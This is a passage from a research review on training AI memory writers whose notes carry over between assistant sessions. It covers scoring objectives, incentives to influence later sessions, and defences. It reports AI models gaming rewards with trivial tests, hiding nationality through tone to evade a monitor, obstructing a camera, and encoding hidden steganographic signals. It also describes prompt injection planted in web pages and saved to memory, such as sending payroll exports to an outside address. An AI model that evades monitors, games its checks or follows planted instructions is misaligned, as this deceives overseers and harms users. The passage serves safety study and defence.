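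| Successor prediction | 44.46 | 46.31 | 91.79% | 92.54% |
| Reference matching | 40.90 | 44.62 | 90.30% | 91.04% |
| Update stability | 48.63 | 49.02 | 94.78% | 94.03% |
| All four | 47.73 | 49.65 | 91.79% | 93.28% |

Reward prediction came first in every column, and the three objectives that concern the memory's content always ranked in the same order. The agent did better the closer the objective was to reward, as one would expect from the decision-theoretic standard. Reference matching, the only one of the three that needs nothing from later steps, did worst. It isn't a reconstruction score, though, because its target is an existing memory and not the source.

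The evidence is weaker than the consistent order suggests. On ALFWorld, reward prediction beat plain imitation by four tasks out of 134. On ScienceWorld, its lead grew from 3.8 to 8.4 points with further training, but about two thirds of that growth came from a drop in the baseline. Choi and colleagues used a single random seed, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs. Update stability has nothing to do with reward, yet it came within half a point of reward prediction on ScienceWorld before further training. With a smaller Qwen model on ALFWorld, reward prediction again came first, but successor prediction was slightly ahead of the baseline.

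It is also unclear whether the memories improved at all. The part of the model that writes memories shares trainable weights with the part that chooses actions, so learning to predict reward may have improved the choice of actions directly. The objectives apply to internal states, not the memory text, and those states have already taken in the reference memory. Choi and colleagues did not measure how any objective affected errors in the memory. They traced errors only in one attempt by a baseline model, whose memory kept describing an unknown substance in a pot that observations repeatedly showed was empty. Finally, each memory lasted for a single task of at most 50 steps, so the results apply to memory between sessions only by analogy.

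### Rebuilding a text and using it

Experiments with memory in trained caches and weights more directly compare how well a memory reproduces a text with how useful it is. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) keep a language model frozen and train a small key-value cache to stand in for a long text. One version of the cache, trained to predict each next token of a set of financial reports, memorised them almost perfectly with 107 times less storage than the full cache. But it did well only when asked to reproduce the text, and poorly on other kinds of question about the reports.

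Their own method, Self-Study, has the model practise using the text by holding short conversations with itself. A program starts each conversation by giving the model a chunk of the text and a general prompt, such as a request for a question or a summary. Training then adjusts the cache until the model's next-token probabilities with the cache match those with the chunk in context. Across several long-document benchmarks, Self-Study matched the quality of keeping the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. Matching the probabilities contributes to this result. When the cache was trained on the same conversations with ordinary next-token training, the score on a translation test was 24.9 instead of 33.5.

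This is fairly close to memory between sessions because one cache serves many later queries, although the queries all concern the stored text. Self-Study needs only the source and the memory, so its loss is an immediate score. It differs from reconstruction in the task the reader performs. The developer still has to guess how the memory will be used later, but the guess can be as broad as "someone will ask questions, want summaries and apply the material".

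In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) store information about a text in some of a model's weights by training the model as it reads, with one step for each stretch of about 1,000 tokens. An earlier method of this kind gives each layer a reconstruction loss, which trains it to recover each token's value vector from its key vector. Tandon and colleagues replace these losses with a single next-token loss at the end of the network. They also train the model's starting weights so that the updates made while reading help it predict the text that follows.

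A 760-million-parameter model with no such updates had a test loss of 2.827. The reconstruction version, slightly simplified, reached 2.819, an improvement of 0.008. Replacing its reconstruction losses with next-token training lowered the loss to 2.806, which is 0.021 below the model without updates. The test favours next-token training because it measures next-token prediction, but predicting further text was also the memory's purpose.

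Neither method was good at exact recall. In a test that hides a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model with full attention found it 99% of the time. Tandon and colleagues' method found it 6% of the time and the reconstruction method 1%, compared with 7% for a model that attended only to the latest 8,000 tokens. Since the reconstruction method did no better, dropping the reconstruction losses evidently did not cause the poor recall.

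Next-token prediction did worse than the alternative in *Cartridges* but better in the paper by Tandon and colleagues. The formula is the same in both, but it is applied to different text. In *Cartridges*, it trains the cache to predict the text that the cache stores, which rewards recitation. Tandon and colleagues use it to train the starting weights so that the updated model predicts text it hasn't stored yet, which rewards keeping whatever information helps with that prediction. Only this second objective resembles how the memory is used later.

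### Direct checks and later answers

Training experiments show what happens when a developer optimises a score. To measure how well a score predicts usefulness, a researcher could instead score each entry when the writer stores it, follow the entry through later sessions, and correlate the score with how much the entry helped. If anyone has published such a study for memory entries, it isn't well known.

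The nearest evidence, from *Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026), compares whole histories. The researchers wrote 30 short histories in which facts change over time, then had language models turn them into 147 emails, meeting notes and other documents. Because the facts were written first, the correct contents of memory are known at every stage. After each document, they checked what share of the correct claims a memory system held, and at the end they asked it questions. The test resembles memory between sessions because the system has to keep and revise facts as new documents arrive.

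The two scores differed by 16 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points in 44% of the histories. For the one system tested, checking the memory directly only roughly predicted how well it answered questions. Two of the benchmark's six categories are designed to make the scores disagree. In one, the memory is wrong but a strong reader can still work out the answer from what it retrieves. In the other, the memory is right but the wording of the question makes the entry hard to find.

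Both problems also occur outside the benchmark. A third problem is that the reader may find the right entry and ignore it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) defines an "ignore rate" as the share of tasks in which the agent's actions failed to use every needed value, counting only tasks where the retrieved memory contained them all. An immediate score can't detect any of these three problems from the source and the memory alone, so they limit how well even a perfect measure of the memory's contents could predict later success.

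Close agreement between the two scores across histories would not be enough for training. Some histories are easier both to store and to answer questions about, which alone can make the scores rise and fall together. But a training method such as GRPO has to choose between several memories of the same history. A pattern found across finished systems also may not hold once a system is trained on the score, as with Liu and colleagues' compressors.

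### When nobody knows the later tasks

Defenders of reconstruction can reply that the later tasks are usually unknown. A writer trained on known tasks learns to drop whatever those tasks don't need, and a new kind of task may need what was dropped. Eyuboglu and colleagues make the same point about their caches, which have to be ready before anyone knows the queries. Kim and colleagues' tests support this, since caches pruned for one question worked poorly for others.

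How much weight this deserves depends on how often the tasks change. Return to the logs and preferences, and suppose that a share $\lambda$ of later questions is of an unfamiliar kind, spread over the source in proportion to its length, while the rest follow the known pattern. The two memories then have usefulness

$$U(A) = 0.05(1-\lambda) + 0.70\lambda \qquad U(B) = 0.80(1-\lambda) + 0.20\lambda$$

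They are equal at $\lambda = 0.6$, so reconstruction gives the right choice only if more than 60% of later questions are unfamiliar. That seems unlikely for an assistant that works on the same payroll system every week, but it may not be for a general assistant with a new user.

The reply also assumes that unfamiliar questions will be spread across the text in proportion to length, but a developer who doesn't know the questions has no reason to expect that. Suppose the developer knows only that 85% of questions will concern either the logs or the preferences. If the writer can split its space equally and restore half of each part, usefulness is 0.425 however those questions divide. Memory A could do much better or have a usefulness of zero, and so could B. A developer who doesn't know the tasks therefore has a reason to cover different kinds of content, including short ones, and a score that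 counts tokens doesn't reward that.

A developer can seek this breadth by varying the practice tasks. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared one general prompt with a mix of five kinds of prompt, none of which mentioned the subject of the documents. The mix raised accuracy on questions about patient records from 43.6% to 48.4% and the translation score from 24.1 to 32.0. It made no significant difference on questions about research papers, perhaps because those questions require less reasoning.

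## Whether an immediate score removes the reason to influence later sessions

An immediate score that only roughly predicts usefulness may still be worth training on if it removes the incentive to influence later sessions. Unlike a usefulness reward, a score computed for the payroll note on Monday evening can't depend on how Thursday goes. But other parts of the training procedure can bring the incentive back.

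An incentive here is a property of the training, not a motive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say an incentive for a behaviour is present when the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it wouldn't. Their main example is a news recommender, which can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. They argue that changing only the learning algorithm, and not the performance measure, can reveal a hidden incentive.

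### Five premises

The argument that immediate scores remove the incentive has five premises:

- The score uses only material that already existed, in its final form, before the write.
- Training adjusts each write only on that write's own score.
- The writer can't alter the source that its score depends on.
- Stored memories don't alter the scorer.
- Nobody selects writers by later results.

If all five are true, Thursday's results can't change the credit that Monday's note receives.

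The premises are needed because Monday's note affects Thursday in any memory system. The note is in the assistant's context on Thursday, so it influences what the assistant does and therefore the transcript that the writer has to summarise. Some transcripts are easier to summarise than others, so Monday's note also affects the score of Thursday's note. The writer has an incentive to influence later sessions when Thursday's score or success feeds back into its training.

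*Agent Incentives* (2021) provides a test for such incentives, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. There can be an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the quantity that training maximises. A recommender trained on clicks has such a path through its users' opinions, because recommendations change opinions and opinions change clicks. A developer can remove this path by rewarding the clicks predicted by a frozen model of each user's preferences. Training then still rewards recommending what the user already wants, but no longer rewards changing the user's opinions. Similarly, no path leads from Monday's note through Thursday's session to a score that uses only Monday's source.

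### Two memories of Monday

Suppose the writer can choose between two memories of Monday's session. Memory A scores 0.80. Memory B scores 0.75 because it leaves out some detail to fit the line "keep each session to one file". If the writer chooses B, the assistant follows that line on Thursday, which makes the session easier to summarise, and Thursday's memory scores 0.90, compared with 0.70 if the writer had chosen A.

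| Training signal for Monday's memory | Memory A | Memory B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Its own score plus 0.25 × the next score | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Its own score plus 0.9 × the next score | 1.43 | 1.56 |

Training on Monday's score alone makes A more likely. If training adds the next score with weight $w$, B comes out ahead when

$$0.75 + 0.90w > 0.80 + 0.70w$$

which is true for any $w$ above 0.25. The threshold is lower if the effect lasts. If B raises every later score by 0.20 and the weights on those scores are $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, B wins once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.2. Memory B might be a good note if the programmer really does prefer short sessions, but the summed scores would favour it even if the programmer hated them.

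Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests in which a worse result now leads to a better one later. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a game in which cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5, but an agent trained only on its current reward should defect. In the other test, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction is zero for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. This raises the current expected squared error by about 0.25 but reduces later error. Standard learning algorithms that used only the current reward or error almost never learned to make this trade, even though the incentive to make it was present.

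### Crediting later results to earlier writes

In MemTrain, Li and colleagues give every memory update the reward for the whole document instead of training each update only on its own score. The memory doesn't change the document's text, so an early update can affect later results only through the memory that the model passes on. If a developer assigned rewards this way across live sessions, training could also reward an early note for changing what people and the assistant do next.

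Adding a usefulness reward also restores the incentive to influence later sessions, however good the immediate score is. If Thursday's success counted ten times as much as the verifier's score, as question answering does in TrustMem, a note could lose 0.05 on the verifier's score and still earn a higher total reward by raising the success rate by more than half a percentage point.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested how much the choice of credit matters when a language model writes text for its own later use. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on that step's reward:

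$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what the step leads to. A judge that reads Monday's note and rates how useful it looks would supply this kind of approval.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the rewriting step credit for the later decision, and the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully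 for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The hints avoided the monitor's penalty, but changing only the nationality label made the model's decisions much less accurate. When each step learned only from its own reward, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the label made little difference.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the coding step easy. It received a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With myopic training, it received less reward and wrote better code. The trivial tests resemble memory B because they were acceptable in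 themselves and made it easier to score well on the next step.

Both training methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how training assigned credit. The experiments had only two steps and took place within single tasks, so they apply to memory between sessions only by analogy. The loan task is a fairly close analogy because the second step depended entirely on text written in the first step.

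One compromise would be to credit a note with the results of only the next few sessions. Farquhar and colleagues examined this in a small grid world where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but the agent can obstruct the camera's view and push in two blocks for extra reward. The more future steps training took into account, the more likely the agent was to learn this trick. In the two-memory example, even looking one session ahead favours B if that session's weight is above 0.25.

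### Excluding one path from the credit

A developer may have a good reason to credit later results, such as rewarding a note for keeping facts that survive several rewrites. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a way to count some later effects and exclude others. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Training then counts every effect of an action except those that pass through the delicate part:

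$$U(a) = \text{return}(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here $a$ is the action under consideration, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part as it would have developed under a default action $\bar a$.

In one illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent pushes that person into the river. The path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so taking it earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short path, because the objective only removes credit for putting the person there.

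For memory, the delicate part could be Thursday's session. The developer would get a Thursday transcript using a default note, then have the writer merge that transcript with memory A or memory B and score the result. Memory B could then no longer raise its score by making Thursday's session simpler. If the merged memory scored 0.70 in both cases, A would stay ahead by 0.05 at every value of $w$. But if the merge preserved A's facts better than B's, A would get credit for that.

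It is hard to know what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't determine these path-specific effects. A developer also needs a simulator, further assumptions or an approximation, such as holding the delicate part at its initial value. In a simulated recommender, three approximations all reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained, because recommendations can change preferences even when the recommender has no incentive to change them.

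### When the same model acts and writes

The payroll assistant does Monday's work and also writes the note, so its actions help determine the source transcript. If training treats the session and the note as one attempt and applies the note's score to every token in both, it reinforces habits such as opening fewer files or asking fewer questions, because they make the transcript easier to rebuild from a hundred-word note. The higher score comes on the same day, so this isn't a cross-session incentive. But the same model also works on Thursday, and it brings those habits to that session.

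When the memory consists of vectors, a stop-gradient like the one in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* prevents the memory's score from training the assistant to keep sessions simple. For a written note, a developer can get a similar effect by applying the note's reward only to the note's tokens. However, the model uses the same weights to write notes and to act in the session, so training on notes may still change how it acts.

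Training a separate writer on recorded sessions gives stronger protection. Zhang and colleagues trained SumOne this way, keeping the agents that would later use its summaries outside the training loop. The next part of a recording doesn't change in response to a summary, so even if a developer gave weight to later scores, the writer couldn't raise its score by simplifying what came next. Recorded sessions therefore give much of the protection of a path-specific objective, without a simulator.

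The protection weakens if the developer later trains the writer on sessions in which an assistant used the writer's notes, because those recordings already contain the notes' effects.

### Easy sessions and good notes

The five premises concern the credit for one note, but training changes the writer, which produces the notes in every session. A writer that often produces notes like B will mostly have simple sessions to summarise, so its notes will tend to score well even if they aren't good for those sessions.

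Suppose that after a note like A, another note like A scores 0.70 and a note like B scores 0.65. After a note like B, the scores are 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B. A is better by 0.05 in both cases. But if nine in ten notes follow a note of their own kind, A averages 0.725 and B averages 0.875. A training method that compares these averages will favour B, even though it gives each note only its own immediate score.

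Krueger and colleagues found this effect in the cooperation game with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards the agent received after taking it. They set the algorithm to ignore future rewards, yet 10 of 30 agents kept cooperating most of the time. The agents tended to repeat their actions, so they usually cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. The behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But it depended on special starting conditions, including a built-in memory of a poor reward for defecting, and without these the agents always learned to defect.

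Comparing candidates from the same state, as SumOne's training does, removes this advantage because an easy history raises all their scores equally. In the example, A would win every comparison by 0.05. The advantage would remain if a developer trained on one note per live session and compared scores across sessions.

### Scorers shaped by later sessions

A note's score can also depend on later sessions if the scorer is trained on them. Suppose a developer collects notes for a month, trains the scorer on that month's sessions, and only then scores the notes. A note from early in the month has influenced some of the sessions that trained its scorer. Freezing the scorer before the writer produces any notes prevents this.

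But a frozen scorer can still receive text that the writer produced earlier. TrustMem's verifier reads old entries, for example, so wording in an old entry could make the verifier more lenient with new ones. Under local credit, the old entry isn't rewarded for this, but the new score is still wrong. The writer can also try to influence the scorer directly through the new note. Farquhar and colleagues prove in *MONA* that their method removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but the incentive to influence the current reward remains. In their example, an agent could still gain by persuading a human rater that its action will have good results.

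Freezing the scorer doesn't help if it was already trained to reward the wrong notes. Suppose a developer fits a scorer to the results of past notes, and some of those notes led to quick successes by discouraging difficult checks. The scorer will then give high scores to new notes that do the same. Although a new note's score doesn't depend on what happens in the session that later uses it, it still depends on the outcomes of many earlier sessions.

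*MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safer end, the overseer predicts how it could complete the task itself after the proposed step. Asking a prediction market is riskier because, in the loan task for example, traders might notice the hints about nationality and forecast a high reward without saying why. At the other end, the overseer runs the task and uses the final result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes this range as an open problem, because the method's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

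Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the riskier approaches, again with loan applications. A frozen model made a decision from each rewritten application, and the researchers used the result of that decision as the approval for the rewrite. The writer soon learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it. Freezing the decision-maker stops the two models from developing a code together, but the writer can still find wording that already influences the decision-maker. A developer who scored Monday's note by simulating Thursday's session with a frozen assistant would face the same problem.

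### Notes that predict the next session

Some training methods score a memory by how well it predicts the text that follows. If that text is a later conversation with the assistant, the memory can help make its own prediction come true. For example, a note that says Thursday's conversation will be about holiday pay may lead the assistant to raise the subject.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied forecasters whose predictions can affect the outcome. They found that the prediction with the highest expected score generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes. A note trained this way might therefore contain an inaccurate prediction if that made Thursday easier to predict overall.

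A stop-gradient changes this incentive by making training treat Thursday's conversation as given, but training still adjusts the note towards whatever would have predicted that conversation. According to *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, repeated training leads to a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is accurate once someone has made it. There may be several of these. "Thursday will be about holiday pay" and "Thursday will be about overtime" could each come true if the assistant follows whichever one it reads. The paper also warns that a system trained with stop-gradients may still optimise outcomes to find a fixed point, possibly with bad consequences. A score based only on Monday's transcript avoids the problem because the note can't change a conversation that has already happened.

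### Choosing among trained writers

Even if training meets every condition so far, a developer may train several writers and release the one with the best later results. Writers differ partly by chance. If one tends to produce notes like B, and those notes improve the later results, the developer is more likely to release that writer, even though its training never favoured such notes.

Krueger and colleagues tested repeated selection of this kind using population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners still used only current rewards or errors. With selection added, they often cooperated in the game and, in the other test, often made the prediction that increased their current error. They did so more often with larger populations and more frequent selection. A large population is more likely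 to include a learner that happens to give up current reward or accuracy, and selection then copies it.

In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection among 20 recommenders made them more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, selection was associated with more change only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners could exploit the opportunity to influence users.

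Selection by benchmark results is common and usually much milder than repeatedly copying the best of hundreds of writers. Zhang and colleagues compared a few settings for SumOne's masking and length penalty on two benchmarks, LongMemEval-S and DeepSearchQA. LongMemEval-S uses fixed chat histories, so a summary can't improve its result by changing later sessions. DeepSearchQA measures an agent that continues to search after reading the summary, so the result includes any influence the summary has on the agent. Choosing once among a few settings exerts far less pressure, but the pressure adds up if a developer does this for every new version.

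Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now, the next learner in that copy benefits instead. For memory, this would mean giving each writer's notes to sessions that another writer will summarise. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in the two simple tests, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It had no significant effect on the changes caused by selection in the news simulation, where the copies of the environment grew apart over time, as different users' histories would.

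A developer could instead choose among writers using only their immediate scores on recorded sessions that none of them trained on. That would remove the selection pressure, but the highest-scoring writer might not produce the most useful notes. The developer could still test that writer's usefulness once before release, because deciding whether to release a single writer creates much less pressure than picking the best of many.

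## How a high-scoring memory can still change later sessions

Suppose a developer has met every condition for removing the cross-session incentive. It is then easy to conclude that the notes are harmless, but that conclusion runs together three separate claims:

- Training doesn't reward the writer for influencing later sessions.
- The writer has no tendency to influence later sessions.
- The memory has no influence on later sessions.

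An immediate score is directly relevant only to the claim about training. The claim about the memory is false for any useful note, since a note written on Monday is meant to change what the assistant does on Thursday. The claim about the writer's tendencies remains open, because a model has habits from all its other training, and training on the score corrects only the habits that affect the score.

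### Choices that the score leaves open

Suppose four choices in the payroll note don't affect its score: whether it mentions the database or the bug first, whether it calls the bug a "bug" or a "fault", whether it says the programmer "wants" or "prefers" to see plans, and which of two equally credited facts fills its last few words. That makes $2^4 = 16$ versions with the same score, and a choice among them can carry $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. The score doesn't govern these bits, because GRPO gets no training signal from drafts that score equally.

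Four bits is very little information, but writing "prefers" instead of "wants" might be enough to make Thursday's assistant change a file without asking. A hundred such notes could carry 400 bits. Because real scores are noisy, the writer can also choose more or less freely among versions with nearly equal scores.

A preference from other training may settle the choice of wording. For example, a model also trained to finish tasks quickly might favour wording that pushes the next session to finish quickly. The choice can also drift for no particular reason. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school mathematics with a reward for the final answer alone, which left the wording of the reasoning free. They had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the three models, the reasoning was harder to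 follow than after training on worked solutions. Copies trained with different random seeds also had more trouble following one another, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. The third model could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no drift. Drift in memory notes may well be smaller, because the scorer reads the note itself and so constrains its wording more than this reward did.

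### True statements that favour one decision

Suppose on Monday the programmer and the assistant compare two ways to fix the rounding bug, a quick patch and a rewrite. The note accurately lists three advantages of the patch but omits its one drawback, that it will fail when the overtime rules change. The assistant that reads this note on Thursday will probably choose the patch.

This note passes a faithfulness check because the session supports every statement in it. The missing drawback lowers a reconstruction score slightly, about as much as leaving out two lines about an advantage would. A score in bits depends on how hard the drawback is to predict, which has little to do with how much it matters for the decision. A question-based score detects the omission only if one of the questions is about drawbacks.

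*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries change a reader's decision. Language models condensed 300 sections of company filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged each company's outlook as good, bad or neutral, once from the original and once from the summary. With summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, the judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings, compared with 7.0% when the models reread the original. The paper describes the summaries as fluent and factually plausible, but they tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context restored the original judgment in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16 to 19% for adding the same number of other facts.

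Selecting text by its information content did not help. LLMLingua, a method that deletes tokens with little information, changed 49.8% of the judgments, although the broken sentences it leaves may partly explain this.

The summarisers also differed in whether they made companies look better or worse. Nothing in the experiment rewarded them for moving the judgment either way, so this is fairly direct evidence that a writer can tilt its reader's decisions without an incentive to do so.

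### An instruction from a malicious page

The influence can also come from someone other than the writer. Suppose that on Monday the assistant opens a web page containing a planted instruction to send all payroll exports to an outside address, and the page's text enters the transcript. A note could record that the instruction came from a web page, or it could state only "send payroll exports to this address". A strict faithfulness check would reject the second version because it omits the source, but a check that only looks for matching content would accept it. Reconstruction rewards either version because both help restore the page. An unfamiliar address is also hard to predict, so a score in bits gives extra credit for keeping it.

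The programmer's request to see plans has the same form as the planted instruction. They differ in authority, so a score that doesn't account for the speaker can't be used to tell them apart. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes whether someone had the authority to set a rule, whether memory retained it, and whether the agent later followed it. In its 288 test cases, an agent encounters a planted instruction in one session, then gets an ordinary task in a new session where the original content is no longer available. When memory had retained an instruction from outside content, agents followed it in 59 to 76% of the later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of these tasks on average, the agent followed the instruction and also completed the task with no sign of trouble.

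These rates leave out cases where memory did not retain the instruction, and the test made retention easier by asking the agent to adopt a working convention. The main results come from two models released in 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was also vulnerable. After it saw a web page with an instruction planted in an image, it made the attacker's choice in 40% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

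Companies already do this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some "Summarize with AI" buttons contain hidden instructions meant to be saved in an assistant's memory, for example to remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

### A warning that should change Thursday's session

Suppose Monday's session revealed that the payroll test script deletes live records when run without a certain option. A warning about this may change Thursday's session more than anything else in the note, and it should. The warning would pass a faithfulness check. But it would raise reconstruction and information scores only modestly because it is one line in a long session, so a writer short of space might drop it. A rule against all influence on later sessions would prohibit the warning.

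One way to separate informing from steering is to compare the decision a reader makes from the note with the one they would have made from the whole source. Under this standard, which Lee and colleagues call information fidelity, a note informs if the decisions match and steers if they differ. The warning therefore informs, and the one-sided note about the patch steers. A warning can also steer if it overstates the danger, as "never run the payroll scripts" would if only one of them is dangerous.

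The comparison doesn't work for the malicious page, because an assistant with Monday's full transcript might follow the planted instruction too. For that page, the developer also has to ask who is entitled to set rules for the project. To apply the standard on Monday, the developer also has to guess what Thursday's assistant will have to decide, much as someone writing a coverage test has to choose the questions.

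### Text that a model can decode and people can't

In these cases, a person could at least read the note and notice the problem, but reconstruction can also reward content that people can't read. In an early example, *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied two networks trained together, one to turn aerial photographs into maps and the other to turn maps back into photographs. Training rewarded realistic maps and accurate reconstructions. Many different photographs fit the same map, so the visible details of a map shouldn't be enough to reconstruct the original photograph exactly. Yet the second network correctly restored black dots on a white roof that was plain grey on the map.

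The first network had hidden the missing detail in variations too faint for people to see. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression. The reconstructor had become more sensitive to faint signals during training, so the two networks were effectively cooperating. A memory writer faces similar pressures if it must produce a short, natural-looking note from which a reconstructor can restore a long session.

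Text is harder to use this way because words can't vary by tiny amounts, but training for reconstruction can still make it unreadable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, they first trained the describer on ordinary summaries and then penalised it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The text stayed readable, and they found no hidden codes, though they expect enough optimisation would eventually produce them.

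Readable descriptions often got the theme right but the details wrong, and the rate of checkable falsehoods stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recover the activation. A description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple classifiers that read the activations directly were still better at sorting them into categories.

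Models can also write text for other models without any special training. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents without keeping them readable to people. In a small test with 30 questions, university students answered less accurately from the compressed text than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. On LoCoMo, a test of memory across many conversations, accuracy was 62.5% with compressed memories, 61.1% with ordinary summaries and 64.8% with the original text. The compressed memories and the summaries each used roughly half as many tokens as the original. A developer who looks only at later performance might therefore prefer the unreadable version.

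### Remedies and their costs

A fixed format limits the writer's choices. Zhang and colleagues give SumOne 13 headings, including "Decisions" and "Risks / open issues". The warning about the test script has an obvious place there, and a person can spot an empty heading more easily than a missing sentence. But the format doesn't determine which risks the writer lists, and it takes up space. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) tested five short texts. Structured notes scored 1.00 on both measures of what they preserved, while ordinary prose scored between 0.52 and 0.67. But the structured notes were only 15 to 41% shorter than the originals, while the prose was 62 to 76% shorter. Notes in JSON, a format designed for software, were longer than the original in four of the cases.

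Source links for each entry help readers check what a note contains, but finding omissions requires searching the source. Lee and colleagues had two models summarise each filing and an agent look up their disagreements in the original before choosing a summary. This lowered the share of changed judgments from 31.5% to 19.5% and raised the total cost from $6.69 to $9.07. A simpler method, asking a single model to keep the relevant caveats and comparisons, achieved most of that improvement, lowering the share to 21.2% for $8.06.

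A system can defend against planted instructions by tracking where text came from, as Veracium does, treating outside text as quoted data, and letting only the user and the developer set rules. Some legitimate rules also come from documents, such as a project's coding guidelines, so someone then has to approve them. Source labels may not be enough if the model can ignore them. Wang and colleagues tested a related kind of label, a field stating where a rule applied. When the field didn't match the later task, agents followed the planted rule less often, but still in 62 to 67% of the cases where memory had retained the rule. Software that enforces the restriction outside the model would be more reliable.

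A frozen reconstructor, such as SumOne's, can't develop a private code with the writer, but the writer can still exploit its existing quirks. Chu and colleagues held their second network fixed and could still make it produce almost any photograph they wanted by adding an invisible signal to a map. Using several reconstructors, or an independent one as in *SemanticZip* (2026), makes such quirks less useful but costs more to run. Neither approach guarantees that people can read the notes, because models from different companies can often read the same dense text. Zhu and colleagues found that six models kept 96 to 99.5% of their usual accuracy on one set of documents when GPT-5.4 wrote the compressed versions.

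A penalty for drifting away from ordinary language addresses readability more directly. Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The proof relies on a perfect score requiring complete certainty in the best answer, which their measure counts as infinitely far from human language. It doesn't establish how much reward is lost, and they didn't measure the loss, so a memory writer might give up very little reward by staying readable.

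Finally, a separate model can paraphrase each note before the system stores it. This should disrupt codes that depend on exact wording, much as JPEG compression disrupted the hidden signal in the maps. But paraphrasing can also damage commands and error messages that the reader needs word for word, and the second model may add its own errors or bias. Nor does paraphrasing change which facts the writer selected. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) instructs one paraphraser to preserve every fact, nuance, tone and intent. Such a paraphraser would remove the payroll writer's choices of order and of "bug" or "fault", but it would keep the difference between "wants" and "prefers" and the choice of the final fact. The two bits it keeps, out of four, are the most likely to affect what Thursday's assistant does.
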